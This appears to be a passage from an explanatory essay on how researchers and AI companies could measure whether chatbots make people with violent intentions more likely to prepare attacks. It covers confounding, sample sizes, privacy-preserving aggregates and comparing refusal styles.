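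To study people with violent intentions, researchers would have to use real cases. They could take people whom police or prevention programs had identified as intending violence, and match those who used AI with those who didn't by age, ideology, country, year and the kind of attack they had in mind. They would then compare the share of each group that went on to prepare. This requires records of people who stopped before preparing, because researchers can't calculate that share from plotters alone.

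Even a carefully matched comparison of AI users and non-users could mislead. Suppose that 40% of strongly committed people prepare an attack, compared with 10% of the rest, and that AI has no effect on either group. If 70 of 100 AI users are strongly committed, compared with 30 of 100 non-users, then 31 users and 19 non-users would prepare attacks. AI would appear to raise preparation by more than half. Researchers could correct for this only if the files recorded how committed each person was before using AI, which they often wouldn't. The files would also omit people whom nobody reported.

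AI companies have enough users to study rare behavior. At the invented country's rate, a chatbot with a billion adult users would have 10,000 who intend an attack. That is more than twice as many as researchers would need to detect a rise in the attempt rate from 1% to 2%. To protect privacy, an automated system could sort conversations, remove names and release only totals, such as how many people who mentioned a violent wish later asked about practical preparations.

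A company could not ethically give dangerous help to a random half of these users, but it could study changes it makes anyway, such as introducing a safeguard in one country before another. It could also vary how its model refuses, showing some users a plain refusal and others a refusal that suggests talking to someone, and compare how many in each group return to the subject. The comparison would be evidence of whether a particular response discourages people.

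The 10,000 would be hard to pick out from the far larger number of harmless users who mention violence. Companies also can't see whether someone bought materials or attacked anyone, so an independent body would have to link the accounts to police records, which would bring back many of the privacy risks the totals were meant to avoid. And the data would leave out people who never mention their intentions to a chatbot or who use a private model, and AI may affect them differently.
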